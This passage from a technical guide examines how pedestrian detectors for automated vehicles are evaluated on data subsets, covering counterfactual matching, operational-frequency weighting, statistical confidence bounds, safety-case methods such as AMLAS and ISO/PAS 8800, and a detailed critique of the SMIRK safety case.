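Splitting the data leaves each part with only half of an already rare subset, so the team may have to record more. It may not need much more, because confirming a serious weakness takes far less data than showing that a limit is met.

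Once a subset is confirmed, engineers add it to the formal list with its own limit. If they use either part of the data to repair the detector, they need new recordings for the safety case, as with any test data. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that a search tool can create a false sense of security and should not replace tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

### Whether the named attribute is the cause

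The detector does perform worse on a confirmed subset, but the attribute that names the subset may not be the cause. If the people with umbrellas were mostly filmed at night, the errors may come from darkness, in which case collecting more daytime images of people with umbrellas would waste money.

*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) tested this on simulated pedestrians. The CARLA simulator picks its pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D figures, and a model that labels every pixel of an image did worse on some figures than on others. The paper measured the model's IoU for each of 24,424 pedestrians and compared the two weakest figures, numbers 9 and 23, with the four best.

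Comparing average IoU between two groups can mislead if pedestrians in one group happen to be farther away or behind more obstacles. The analysis therefore paired each pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other group, based on distance, visibility, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. It discarded pairs that were not similar enough and averaged the differences in IoU over the rest.

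| Compared with | Figure 9, plain gap | Figure 9, matched gap | Figure 23, plain gap | Figure 23, matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Figure 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Figure 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Figure 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Before matching, the gaps for figures 9 and 23 are almost the same. After matching, the gap nearly vanishes for figure 9 but grows for figure 23. Figure 9 apparently just appeared in harder situations, so adding more training images of it would do little good, but more images of figure 23 might help.

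The figure 9 pedestrians matched to figure 8 pedestrians had an average IoU of 0.51, while the unmatched ones had 0.39. The real cause is probably something more common among the unmatched ones.

The method can only match attributes that somebody recorded, and lighting was not recorded. Each figure also combines body shape, clothing and skin colour, so the result for figure 23 does not show which of these lowers the model's performance. The analysis used the same images the model had been trained on, and it left out the pedestrians the model missed completely, who matter most for safety.

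### Children, skin tone and the size of a person in the image

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the study mentioned earlier for its hand-made labels, Li, Chen and colleagues compared eight pedestrian detectors on real street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The first version, published in 2023 as *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, also reported a gap of about 7.5 points by skin tone. The later version emphasises age.

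Body size could explain much of a gap between children and adults. Take an invented test in which the detector misses 10% of people who appear large in the image and 50% of those who appear small, whatever their age:

| | Large in the image | Small in the image | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adults | 800 | 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 children | 300 | 700 | 38% |

The gap is 20 points, but the detector performs equally well on children and adults who are the same size in the image. More pictures of children might not help, but a higher-resolution camera probably would.

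The gap can still be dangerous, because a car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult, and a child appears smaller at that distance. Matching people by their size in the image helps engineers find the cause of the gap, but they have to compare children and adults at the same distance to find out whether children are at greater risk. A limit for children should apply whatever the cause.

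Lighting complicates the comparison by skin tone in a similar way. If a dataset has more dark-skinned people in night scenes, part of the gap comes from how the data were collected. But if dark skin has less contrast with a dark background, poor light is part of the cause of the failure, and matching images by brightness could hide a real risk. However, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, the earlier study of skin tone in BDD100K, concluded that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap it found.

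### What no search can find

A search can't find a failure in a condition that is missing from the data. If a team recorded only in summer, no algorithm will reveal that its detector fails in snow. Rare conditions can also be missing by chance. A condition that affects one pedestrian in 100,000 has a 37% probability of not appearing in a random test set of 100,000 pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the test data limit every method of this kind, and that the problem grows as the ODD gets broader.

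People whom nobody annotated are also missing. If a condition appears in the images but not in the attribute table, only methods like Spotlight and DOMINO have a chance of finding it.

Finding no weak subsets is therefore poor evidence that none exist. A team can gauge how reliable its search is by planting a failure. For example, it could delete a fifth of the correct detections of people with umbrellas from the results, then have colleagues who don't know about the change run the search. If they miss the planted failure, the team has little reason to trust the same search when it finds no weak subsets.

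## Combining subset results into one figure for operation

To check a detector against an average limit for real driving, a team combines the results for all its subsets, including any weak ones that a search has added to the list. It uses the weighted sum from the first example, but with operational frequencies as the weights:

overall error rate = Σ (operational frequency × error rate in the subset)

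A subset's operational frequency is the share of real encounters that fall into it. The table compares the mix in the example test set with an invented winter mix.

| Subset | Miss rate | Test mix | Adds | Winter mix | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Night, in full view | 2% | 9% | 0.18 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Night, partly hidden | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 5% | 1.00 |
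| Overall | | | 0.83% | | 2.0% |

The same detector misses 2.4 times as many people in winter and exceeds the 1% limit. Long summer days can still bring the yearly average below the limit, so the team has to state whether its claim covers an average year or every season.

### Where the frequencies come from

If the team recorded rare conditions on purpose, the test set can't show how often each condition occurs in operation. The team then needs a sample of ordinary driving, such as logs from customers' cars. Traffic counts and weather records can help, but they usually describe distance or time, while a miss rate per pedestrian has to be weighted by the share of pedestrians met in each condition. A car that covers 30% of its distance at night may meet only 10% of its pedestrians then.

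If the team uses the detector to count pedestrians, it undercounts those the detector tends to miss. In the winter mix, partly hidden pedestrians at night make up 5% of all pedestrians but would make up only 4.1% of detections. To correct for this, the team can divide each subset's count by the detector's recall on that subset, or have annotators label a random sample of the logs.

A subset's estimated share has sampling error even when every encounter is counted correctly. If 50 of 1,000 independent winter encounters involve partly hidden people, the 95% interval for their share runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. At a miss rate of 20%, this subset adds between 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The mix of encounters can also change after release. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, considers a stable mix unlikely early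 in deployment, when testing may also have covered some conditions heavily and others hardly at all.

### One bound from two uncertainties

The simplest way to allow for both uncertainties is to bound each quantity separately and add up the chances that each bound is wrong. The earlier example of stationary objects on a road combined two bounds this way. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Annex C of ISO 21448 has since adopted the method.

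With three subsets, the team has to bound five quantities: the three miss rates and the shares of the two night subsets. Clear days make up the remaining share. Allowing each bound a 1% error probability gives 95% confidence overall. The next table uses the miss counts from the 100,000 test pedestrians, treated as independent, and shares from 1,000 logged encounters.

| Subset | Miss rate | Upper bound | Winter share | Share in the bound |
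|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 0.56% | 60% | 54.5% |
| Night, in full view | 2% | 2.4% | 35% | 38.6% |
| Night, partly hidden | 20% | 23.1% | 5% | 6.9% |

The estimate of 2.0% becomes an upper bound of 2.8%. If the team knew the shares exactly, the same bounds on the miss rates would give 2.3%, so most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the shares. Here the team would lower the bound more by logging ordinary driving than by testing the detector on more people.

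This method is cautious, because it assumes that all five estimates are wrong in the unfavourable direction at once. For tests without any failures, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, found a bound that treats the subsets jointly. They study software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The usual zero-failure bound assumes that the test mix matches the mix in operation. If it doesn't, the bound is approximately

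ln(1/α) × the largest value of *p* / *n* in any subset

where *p* is a subset's share of operation, *n* is the number of tests in it and 1 − α is the confidence level. The largest ratio decides because, in the worst case, all the undetected failures lie in the subset with the fewest tests for its share. The formula treats the shares as known, so a team that has only estimated them should try unfavourable values too.

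Suppose a vehicle handles 3,000 independent pedestrian encounters in the 90:9:1 mix without a failure. This supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate for that mix. In winter, partly hidden people at night make up 5% of encounters, but only 30 of the tests involved them, so the bound rises to 3 × 0.05 / 30, or 0.5%. Adding 120 successful encounters with them and 780 with fully visible people at night would bring it back to 0.1%.

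The effect can be much larger for a subset that the team has hardly tested. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 tests in five classes give a bound of 0.1%, with only six tests in the rarest class. If 10% of operation moves into that class, the exact bound rises to 4.0%, because a system that fails 39% of the time there still has a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and the class now makes up 10.2% of operation. With 300 extra tests in that class, a shift of 10% into any one class raises the bound to at most about 0.22%. With 300 extra tests in every class, the bound stays at 0.1%.

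### The worst subset's bound needs no frequencies

A weighted mean can't exceed its largest component, so if the upper bounds for all subsets are at most 1%, the overall error rate is at most 1% for any mix of subsets, in summer or winter. The team doesn't have to correct for the number of subsets, as with any claim that every subset meets its limit.

Using the highest subset bound suits a team that can't predict where customers will drive, but it is useless if even one subset has a high bound. The highest bound for the example detector is about 22%, so the team could only claim that the overall miss rate is at most about 22%.

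Like the weighted sum, it also requires the data within each subset to resemble operation within that subset. In the earlier example, the winter change of clothes raised the miss rate for partly hidden people at night to 35%. That would invalidate the 22% bound, even though the bound was supposed to hold for every mix of the listed subsets.

### When two detectors change places

Different mixes can also reverse a comparison, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two teams test their detectors on separate recordings:

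| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 20 of 5,000 missed (0.4%) | 45 of 9,000 missed (0.5%) |
| Night | 200 of 5,000 missed (4%) | 50 of 1,000 missed (5%) |
| Total | 220 of 10,000 missed (2.2%) | 95 of 10,000 missed (0.95%) |

Detector A has a lower miss rate than detector B both by day and by night, but its overall miss rate is more than twice as high because half of the pedestrians in its test data were filmed at night. When both detectors are weighted to the same mix of 60% day and 40% night, A misses 1.8% of pedestrians and B misses 2.3%. In the field, the monthly miss rate may likewise rise after a manufacturer releases a better detector in October, because the nights are getting longer.

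The reversal is impossible if both detectors process the same pedestrians. Both totals then use the same weights *w*, and the difference between them is Σ *w* × (A's miss rate − B's miss rate). If A has the lower miss rate in every subset, every term is negative, so A's total is also lower.

Two other reversals remain possible on identical data. First, one detector may be better in some subsets and worse in others, so the ranking depends on the mix. The retrained detector from the first example, with miss rates of 0.3%, 2% and 30%, has a lower overall miss rate than the original in the test mix (0.75% against 0.83%) but a higher one in the winter mix (2.4% against 2.0%). Second, precision can show the true paradox even on the same images, because each subset's weight depends on how many boxes the detector draws there. Suppose A has a precision of 99% on 1,000 detections by day and 80% on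 1,000 at night, while B has 98% on 1,000 by day and 75% on 100 at night. A has higher precision in both subsets, but its overall precision is 89.5% and B's is 95.9%.

### Accident-free miles that make the estimate worse

After release, new data change both the estimated frequencies and the estimated error rates. Popov handles this with a Bayesian model, which starts from a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it as data arrive. One distribution covers the shares of the driving conditions, which must add up to 100%, and each condition has its own distribution for its accident rate. Combining them gives a distribution for the overall accident rate that includes the uncertainty about both the shares and the accident rates. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) had earlier demonstrated a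 similar two-stage method on web services.

In Popov's invented example, a fleet drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. The expected accident rate in the most dangerous condition falls from 0.66% to 0.47% per mile, but that condition's estimated share of driving rises from 10% to 23%. The expected overall rate calculated from these parameters rises from 0.23% to 0.245% per mile. A model that pools all miles does not account for the change in mix, and its expected accident rate falls.

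Popov also tried conservative Bayesian inference on the pooled miles. An assessor using this method states only a few beliefs, such as their confidence that the rate is below a target, and uses the least favourable starting distribution that agrees with them. Before the drive, confidence that the accident rate was at most 0.2% per mile was 41%. Afterwards, it rose to 54% under the supposedly conservative method and fell to 36% under the model with separate conditions.

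The lower figure depends on treating the 500 miles as evidence of how people will use the vehicle. If the manufacturer deliberately sent its test drivers into difficult conditions, those miles should be used to update the accident rates but not the frequencies.

### CUBICS

CUBICS, the framework that Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, applies similar reasoning to a single learned component. They designed it for data from "shadow mode", in which a detector runs in a vehicle without influencing the driving. CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, one for each combination of context values. For example, there are eight situations if the context values are rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night.

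For each situation, CUBICS keeps an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. With no data, uncertainty is 1, so the expected rate is 50%. A second set of opinions describes how often each context value occurs. CUBICS combines these opinions into a frequency for each situation, then weights the success rates by those frequencies to get one overall opinion.

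Sometimes the vehicle can't determine which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% probability of rain and the detector misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. This fractional updating uses all the data, but it can blur the differences the method is meant to show. Suppose fog is present 20% of the time, the vehicle can only ever assign it that probability, and the detector misses 60% of people in fog and 5% in clear air. Both situations receive the same mix of misses and detections, so both estimated miss rates settle at 16%. That is far too low for fog, and more data would increase confidence in the estimate without correcting it.

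Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 driving cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but stayed less certain in rare situations. The true situation was always known in the simulation, so it did not test fractional updating when the situation is uncertain.

They then trained a YOLOv12-Large detector on BDD100K and scored it on the 10,000 validation images, using the dataset's weather and time-of-day labels. Each annotated person counted as one trial.

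| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the low recall in fog. Herd and colleagues list this situation among those where recall looks adequate but data are scarce, which is odd for a recall of 25%. If the 22 people were independent, we could be 95% confident that recall is below about 42%. They may come from only a few images, though, so collecting more images in fog is sensible in any case.

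When CUBICS combined all the situations, it gave the same overall recall as pooling, 65.3%. This was expected because the frequencies and the recall figures came from the same images. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method predicts performance in a different mix of situations.

The combined opinion had 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled one, and the factor was between 15 and 25 for bikes, cars and trucks. By the formula, the combined opinion is as certain as a result from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, so its interval is 4.6 times as wide. Herd and colleagues take this as evidence that pooling is overconfident. But part of the increase may come from the number of situations. Each one starts with the same amount of uncertainty, so dividing the data more finely adds uncertainty even if the detector performs equally well everywhere.

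The starting assumption changed the clear-day figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, but it affected the foggy figure more. The rarest case was a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS gave an expected recall of 33% for this case, with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas calculating recall directly would give 0%.

In the test of wrong context labels mentioned earlier, Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-day results and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce falsely precise estimates. Their formula suggests otherwise for situations with few results. Moving 5% of the clear-day results into fog at dawn or dusk would raise its expected recall from 25% to 61% and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to below 0.01, so a team would see a precise estimate based mostly on clear days.

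The paper acknowledges several other limits of its method. The method counts a distant, hidden person the same as a near, visible one, and treats people within a situation as independent trials with a constant failure rate. It never discounts old data, even if performance has changed since. In a realistic ODD with dozens of context dimensions, many situations would have almost no data. The overall figure also depends on the list of situations being complete.

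### Records that do not say what went wrong

Popov's comparison raises the question of when a conservative method protects a team whose field records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines one case of missing detail. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and the assessor wants to bound the total probability of failure. A detailed log records the two types of failure separately, but a coarse log gives only the total number of failures.

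If the monitor never fails, conservative inference requires the same number of decisions with either log to reach 95% confidence, despite the missing detail.

After one failure, the detailed and coarse logs can give very different results. In one case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining 95% confidence then takes roughly another 10 trillion correct decisions with the detailed log, but about a thousandth of that with the coarse log. If the assessor can't rule out that one type of failure is practically impossible in a good monitor, confidence never recovers with the detailed log.

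This happens because the most sceptical assessor may believe that a good monitor fails only by raising false alarms. A single missed danger then proves that the monitor is not good, however many successes follow. If the log records only "one failure", it could have been a false alarm, so the assessor's confidence can recover. The method is conservative only for the data it is given, and leaving out detail can make its result more optimistic.

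To handle failures of unknown type, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every combination of types that fits the log, then use the lowest value. Two such failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

They also relaxed the assumption that successive decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulated, confidence then rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the vehicle has stayed in easy conditions, in which even a poor monitor rarely fails.

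The study does not cover changes in the operating mix, and its results apply only between significant changes to the software or the environment. It also assumes that someone has judged every decision correctly. Interventions by the monitor are hard to judge because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. The practical lesson for subset evaluation is to log the type and conditions of each failure, since a team can pool detailed records later but can't recover details it didn't store.

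### The part of operation that fits no subset

The weighted sum is complete only if every real encounter belongs to a subset. If the list of postures is "standing", "walking" and "running", it has no place for somebody lying in the road. The team can include such cases by adding a term for the remainder:

overall error rate ≤ Σ over listed subsets (frequency × error rate) + share of the remainder × 100%

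The team assumes that the detector always fails on encounters that fit no subset, so the team only has to bound the share of these encounters. It can randomly sample encounters from ordinary driving and have people try to assign each one to a subset. If 3,000 independent encounters all fit, the share that fits no subset is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

A remainder of 0.1% may still be too large. The earlier allocation allowed the vehicle to fail in 0.1% of all encounters, so the remainder could use up the entire allowance. Showing that it is at most a tenth of the allowance takes almost 30,000 encounters that all fit. This indicates how much data is needed to support the reserve that Salay and colleagues set aside for patterns their analysis had missed.

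The team can also test the remainder as a subset called "other". Fourteen encounters without a failure would show that the failure rate there is below 20%, which cuts the remainder's contribution to a fifth. The fourteen have to be a random sample of the remainder encounters that occur while driving, because a staged collection would contain only unusual cases that somebody had thought of. If the remainder is one encounter in a thousand, the team has to search about 14,000 encounters to find fourteen.

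Some combinations of listed attributes may also be missing from the test data. The Good–Turing method estimates how often these occur in operation by dividing the number of combinations that appear exactly once in a random sample by the sample size. If 300 combinations appear only once among 100,000 encounters, about 0.3% of future encounters will involve a combination that the sample does not contain.

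When the subsets are very small, more of them contain no data. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) divides even a simple two-dimensional example into 62,500 cells and weights each cell's error rate by its estimated frequency. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes that most empty cells will never be filled, because few tiny cells correspond to a physically plausible image. Others will fill as vehicles collect more data, so the method has to estimate an error rate for empty cells.

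None of these calculations accounts for an unlisted attribute within a listed subset, such as an umbrella. Random sampling within the subset includes umbrellas at their natural frequency, but staged recordings may contain none. For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce field testing and found that none can fully replace it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis, including for deciding when to stop and for estimating the remaining risk.

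The size of the remainder is also worth tracking in the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of encounters when the vehicle goes on sale in another country, the bound from the original safety case no longer holds there, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

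## Judging the argument: a published safety case read subset by subset

A subset result supports a safety claim only if somebody explains how. Developers write this explanation down in a safety case so that an assessor, usually someone outside the team, can check each step. Many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing an argument as a tree. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a strategy divides the top claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. Developers attach context and assumptions to the claims, and the argument holds only where these hold.

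For the people partly hidden at night in the earlier allocation, one branch of the tree could contain:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle fails in at most 2% of these encounters |
| Strategy | Argue about each listed subset separately |
| Evidence | 149 independent encounters without a failure, on recordings nobody used in development |
| Context | The ODD, the software version, the confidence cut-off |
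| Assumptions | The labels are right, and the recorded encounters resemble real ones |

The branch also fails if the labels are wrong or a later version uses a different cut-off, though readers tend to look at the evidence first.

### Where subsets enter the argument in AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own results.

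Subsets matter in three of the stages. In the requirements stage, the team has to write performance requirements, such as an accuracy of at least 93%, and robustness requirements, such as detecting people whatever their pose. In the data stage, it checks whether the data cover the ways conditions can vary. One example has 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most real systems can't cover every combination, but they want the team to list the gaps and argue that each is harmless.

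In the verification stage, people who did not develop the model test it on data the developers have not seen. The evidence has to cover the relevant conditions "and combinations thereof". But the guidance sets no minimum number of examples per combination and does not specify whether a limit has to hold in each one, so the team has to decide both.

### When a good test result is not enough

A test result can be correct and still give poor support to the claim it is meant to support. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) therefore identify six points in a safety case where developers have to add a second argument to justify trust in the first. Two of these points concern testing. At one, developers have to show that the test data can reveal faults and represent the conditions of use. At the other, they have to show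 that the measured quantity is a good indicator of the required performance and that the results extend to untested conditions.

The two demands on the data conflict, because a test set full of hard cases reveals more faults but distorts the average. The team then has to correct the average by reweighting.

Burton and colleagues' case study concerns partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small network on street scenes and picked out ten feature maps, which are groups of values inside the network, that responded to the lower half of the body. These maps were active for 80% to 85% of the people in full view. When they masked the lower half of each person, the maps were active for only 5% to 25%. They conclude that the network is sensitive to particular body parts, which a count of misses among partly hidden people would not reveal.

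This is weak evidence of a safety problem. They chose the maps for their response to the lower body, so masking it was bound to reduce that response, and they report no miss rates for the masked people. Still, it's a good reason to split "partly hidden" further, because a detector might detect people whose heads are hidden but miss those whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

### A worked example for ISO/PAS 8800

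Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies similar steps to a stop-sign detector. BSI published the example to show how developers can follow ISO/PAS 8800. The vehicle-level analysis requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and limits false detections and position errors. Hawkins combines all three into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A second requirement is that the detector must meet this minimum over set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

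The second requirement is a useful example because it names the conditions and repeats the number. The choice of metric is less convincing, because average precision covers many confidence cut-offs. A score of 0.90 therefore does not show that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames at the cut-off the vehicle uses. Hawkins notes that the team has to justify the link between the two figures.

The listed ranges make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the team is supposed to have data for every viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or around 1,200 per kind, so the real images could not cover all 1,728 combinations for each kind, even if spread evenly. The team makes up for missing conditions with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

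In verification, the chosen model met the limit only up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such a partial result to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team could restrict the vehicle to driving in lighter fog, but someone would first have to convert 0.5, a setting for altering images, into metres of visibility.

More examples may follow. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists an ISO technical report on the subject as a project that began on June 2, 2026.

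### SMIRK's requirements and subsets

The BSI example gives few results. An assessor can find a full set for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS and published the whole safety case for SMIRK's learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The detector is a small network from several years ago and doesn't show what detectors can do now, but the argument is still worth studying. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), on a newer type of driving model, cites SMIRK among earlier work.

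SMIRK's radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects input that looks unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The ODD is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

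Four of the performance requirements concern detection errors:

- The component finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

Robustness requirements add that the component must "perform as required in all situations" within the ODD, whatever the person's pose, size or appearance.

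Borg and colleagues report results for the full test set, which they call S1, and for eight subsets. The developers ran the internal test, and a separate team ran the verification on different data. The miss rates below are either one minus the published recall or calculated from the published counts. They cover all distances unless the subset is limited to a particular distance range.

| Subset | Internal test, detector alone | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
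|---|---|---|---|
| S1: everyone | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| S2: nearer than 50 m | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| S3: 50 m or farther | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| S4: running | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| S5: walking | 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| S6: "occluded" | 21.7% | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| S7: men | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| S8: women | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| S9: children | no data | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The children's figures look worse than they are for this ODD, because nearly all of those misses occurred more than 80 metres away.

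### 169 misses at the edge of the image

In the internal test, the detector's overall recall was 99.9%, but its recall for "occluded" pedestrians was 78%. Borg and colleagues count pedestrians as occluded if their bounding box touches the edge of the image, because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The simulated road has no other objects that could hide them. The subset has 778 images, 0.6% of the total, and accounts for 169 of the 191 misses.

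The 7% limit applies within 50 metres. The results for this subset are not split by distance, but other published counts give a minimum miss rate. Only 18 of the 191 total misses were farther away than 50 metres, so at least 151 of the 169 in this subset must have been closer. Even if all 778 images in the subset were that close, the miss rate would be at least 19%, nearly three times the limit.

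Borg and colleagues call the result expected, since occlusion is a known difficulty, and record it in a log of erroneous behaviour that engineers can use when designing the rest of the vehicle. They also write that accuracy is consistent across the other subsets, and take this as support for the robustness requirements. However, they never compare this subset's result with the 7% limit, and they conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

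Whether that is right depends on what the limit was meant to cover. On its own, a limit on the component's miss rate within 50 metres reads as a claim about the average, and the measured average of 0.3% is far below it. But the component must also perform as required in all situations. If "as required" includes the 7% limit, the limit applies to each subset, and the detector fails it. Borg and colleagues seem to favour this reading at one point, where they check children separately against the same limits.

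The result may be defensible. The performance requirements apply only when a collision is less than four seconds away, whereas the test images come from a parked car. At 10 metres, the camera's view is only about 8 metres wide, so many people at its edge may be beside the car's path rather than in it. Others will be in full view a moment later. If this is why the misses are acceptable, the safety case should explicitly exclude these images or give them their own limit. The published version does neither, so readers can't tell whether the misses are harmless.

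### One man, one woman and one child

The verification set has 208,884 images but only three people, all from the simulator's catalogue: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The subsets "women", "children" and "men" therefore contain one figure each, shown in some 69,000 images. Each figure goes through the same 616 scripted scenarios, with an average of about 112 images per scenario.

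All the images of children show the same figure, so for a claim about children in general they are a sample of one. SMIRK's ODD contains only the eight figures in its catalogue, one of which is a child, so the result does apply to every child in that simulated world. But it does not show that the requirement would be met for children on a real street.

Even for these three figures, Borg and colleagues compare measured rates with the limits and give no confidence bounds. If the scenarios were independent, 616 without a failure would support an upper bound of about 0.5% for one of the figures. But the scenarios follow a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, so they are not a random sample of how people cross roads.

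### A filter that rejected the construction worker

In verification, the detector alone made 330 false detections within 80 metres, about twice the permitted rate. The filter reduced them to 23, well below the limit. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds pictures badly when they are unlike those it was trained on, and the filter rejects them.

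It also rejected real people:

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues don't explain the jump in the first row. It may have occurred because work clothes differed from the clothes in the filter's training data, which contained three other figures: a man and a woman in business or casual clothes and another man in a business suit.

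The overall miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still below the 7% limit. The tables don't give the construction worker's miss rate, but we can estimate it from them. With the filter on, there were 2,927 misses within 50 metres. The child accounted for 249 and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so his miss rate is about 8.9%, above the limit.

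The miss rate for men nearer than 50 metres exceeds 7%, but neither of the published subsets that include them shows this. The miss rate is 3.8% for men over all distances and 3.4% for all three figures nearer than 50 metres. Borg and colleagues did examine one figure by distance, but they chose the child, whom they call the "most troublesome slice", and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres.

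The misses for the man probably come in long runs, because SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting an object for the rest of the scenario once the filter has rejected it. The verification results fit this. Within 80 metres, 2,972 misses produced 3,499 overlapping five-image sequences with at least two misses. If the misses had been far apart, there would have been no such sequences.

Tests of the complete system did not catch the problem. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the person was too close for the car to stop. The construction worker appeared in only four of the drives. If the system failed to brake for him in one of every twelve approaches on average, it would still pass all four drives about 70% of the time. The team also repeated the drives with slightly altered speeds and distances,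 but this adds little independent evidence.

### What the case does well

The published tables made these calculations possible. If a manufacturer had reported only a miss rate of 3.2%, an assessor could not have done them. Borg and colleagues also released the code, the safety case and 185 GB of data.

No figure appears in more than one of the training, internal test and verification sets. This is stricter than splitting by recording, which can put the same person in both training and test data. Engineers from one company led the development, and engineers from another led the verification. Both groups belonged to the same research project, but the verification engineers had no part in training the model.

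The team also gave technical and ethical reasons for its choice of subsets and published the unflattering results. The last step of the argument is weak because the team did not compare every subset of the complete system with the limit.

### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can start with the following questions. Several of them turn up further problems in SMIRK.

1. **Where does the limit come from?** SMIRK's 93% is taken from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable in their system, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.
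2. **Is it the same limit in the requirements and in the results?** SMIRK's requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image sequences. The results table allows 3%. With the filter, the measured share was 2.3%, which passes the second version and fails the first.
3. **What is the rate a share of?** The published 3.2% counts images without any pedestrian in the denominator. Divided by images with a pedestrian, the miss rate is 3.4%. The difference is small here but could be large in a subset where most images are empty.
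4. **Did the team test what it will release?** The results for the detector alone stop being evidence once a filter can overrule it. The same goes for a changed cut-off or camera.
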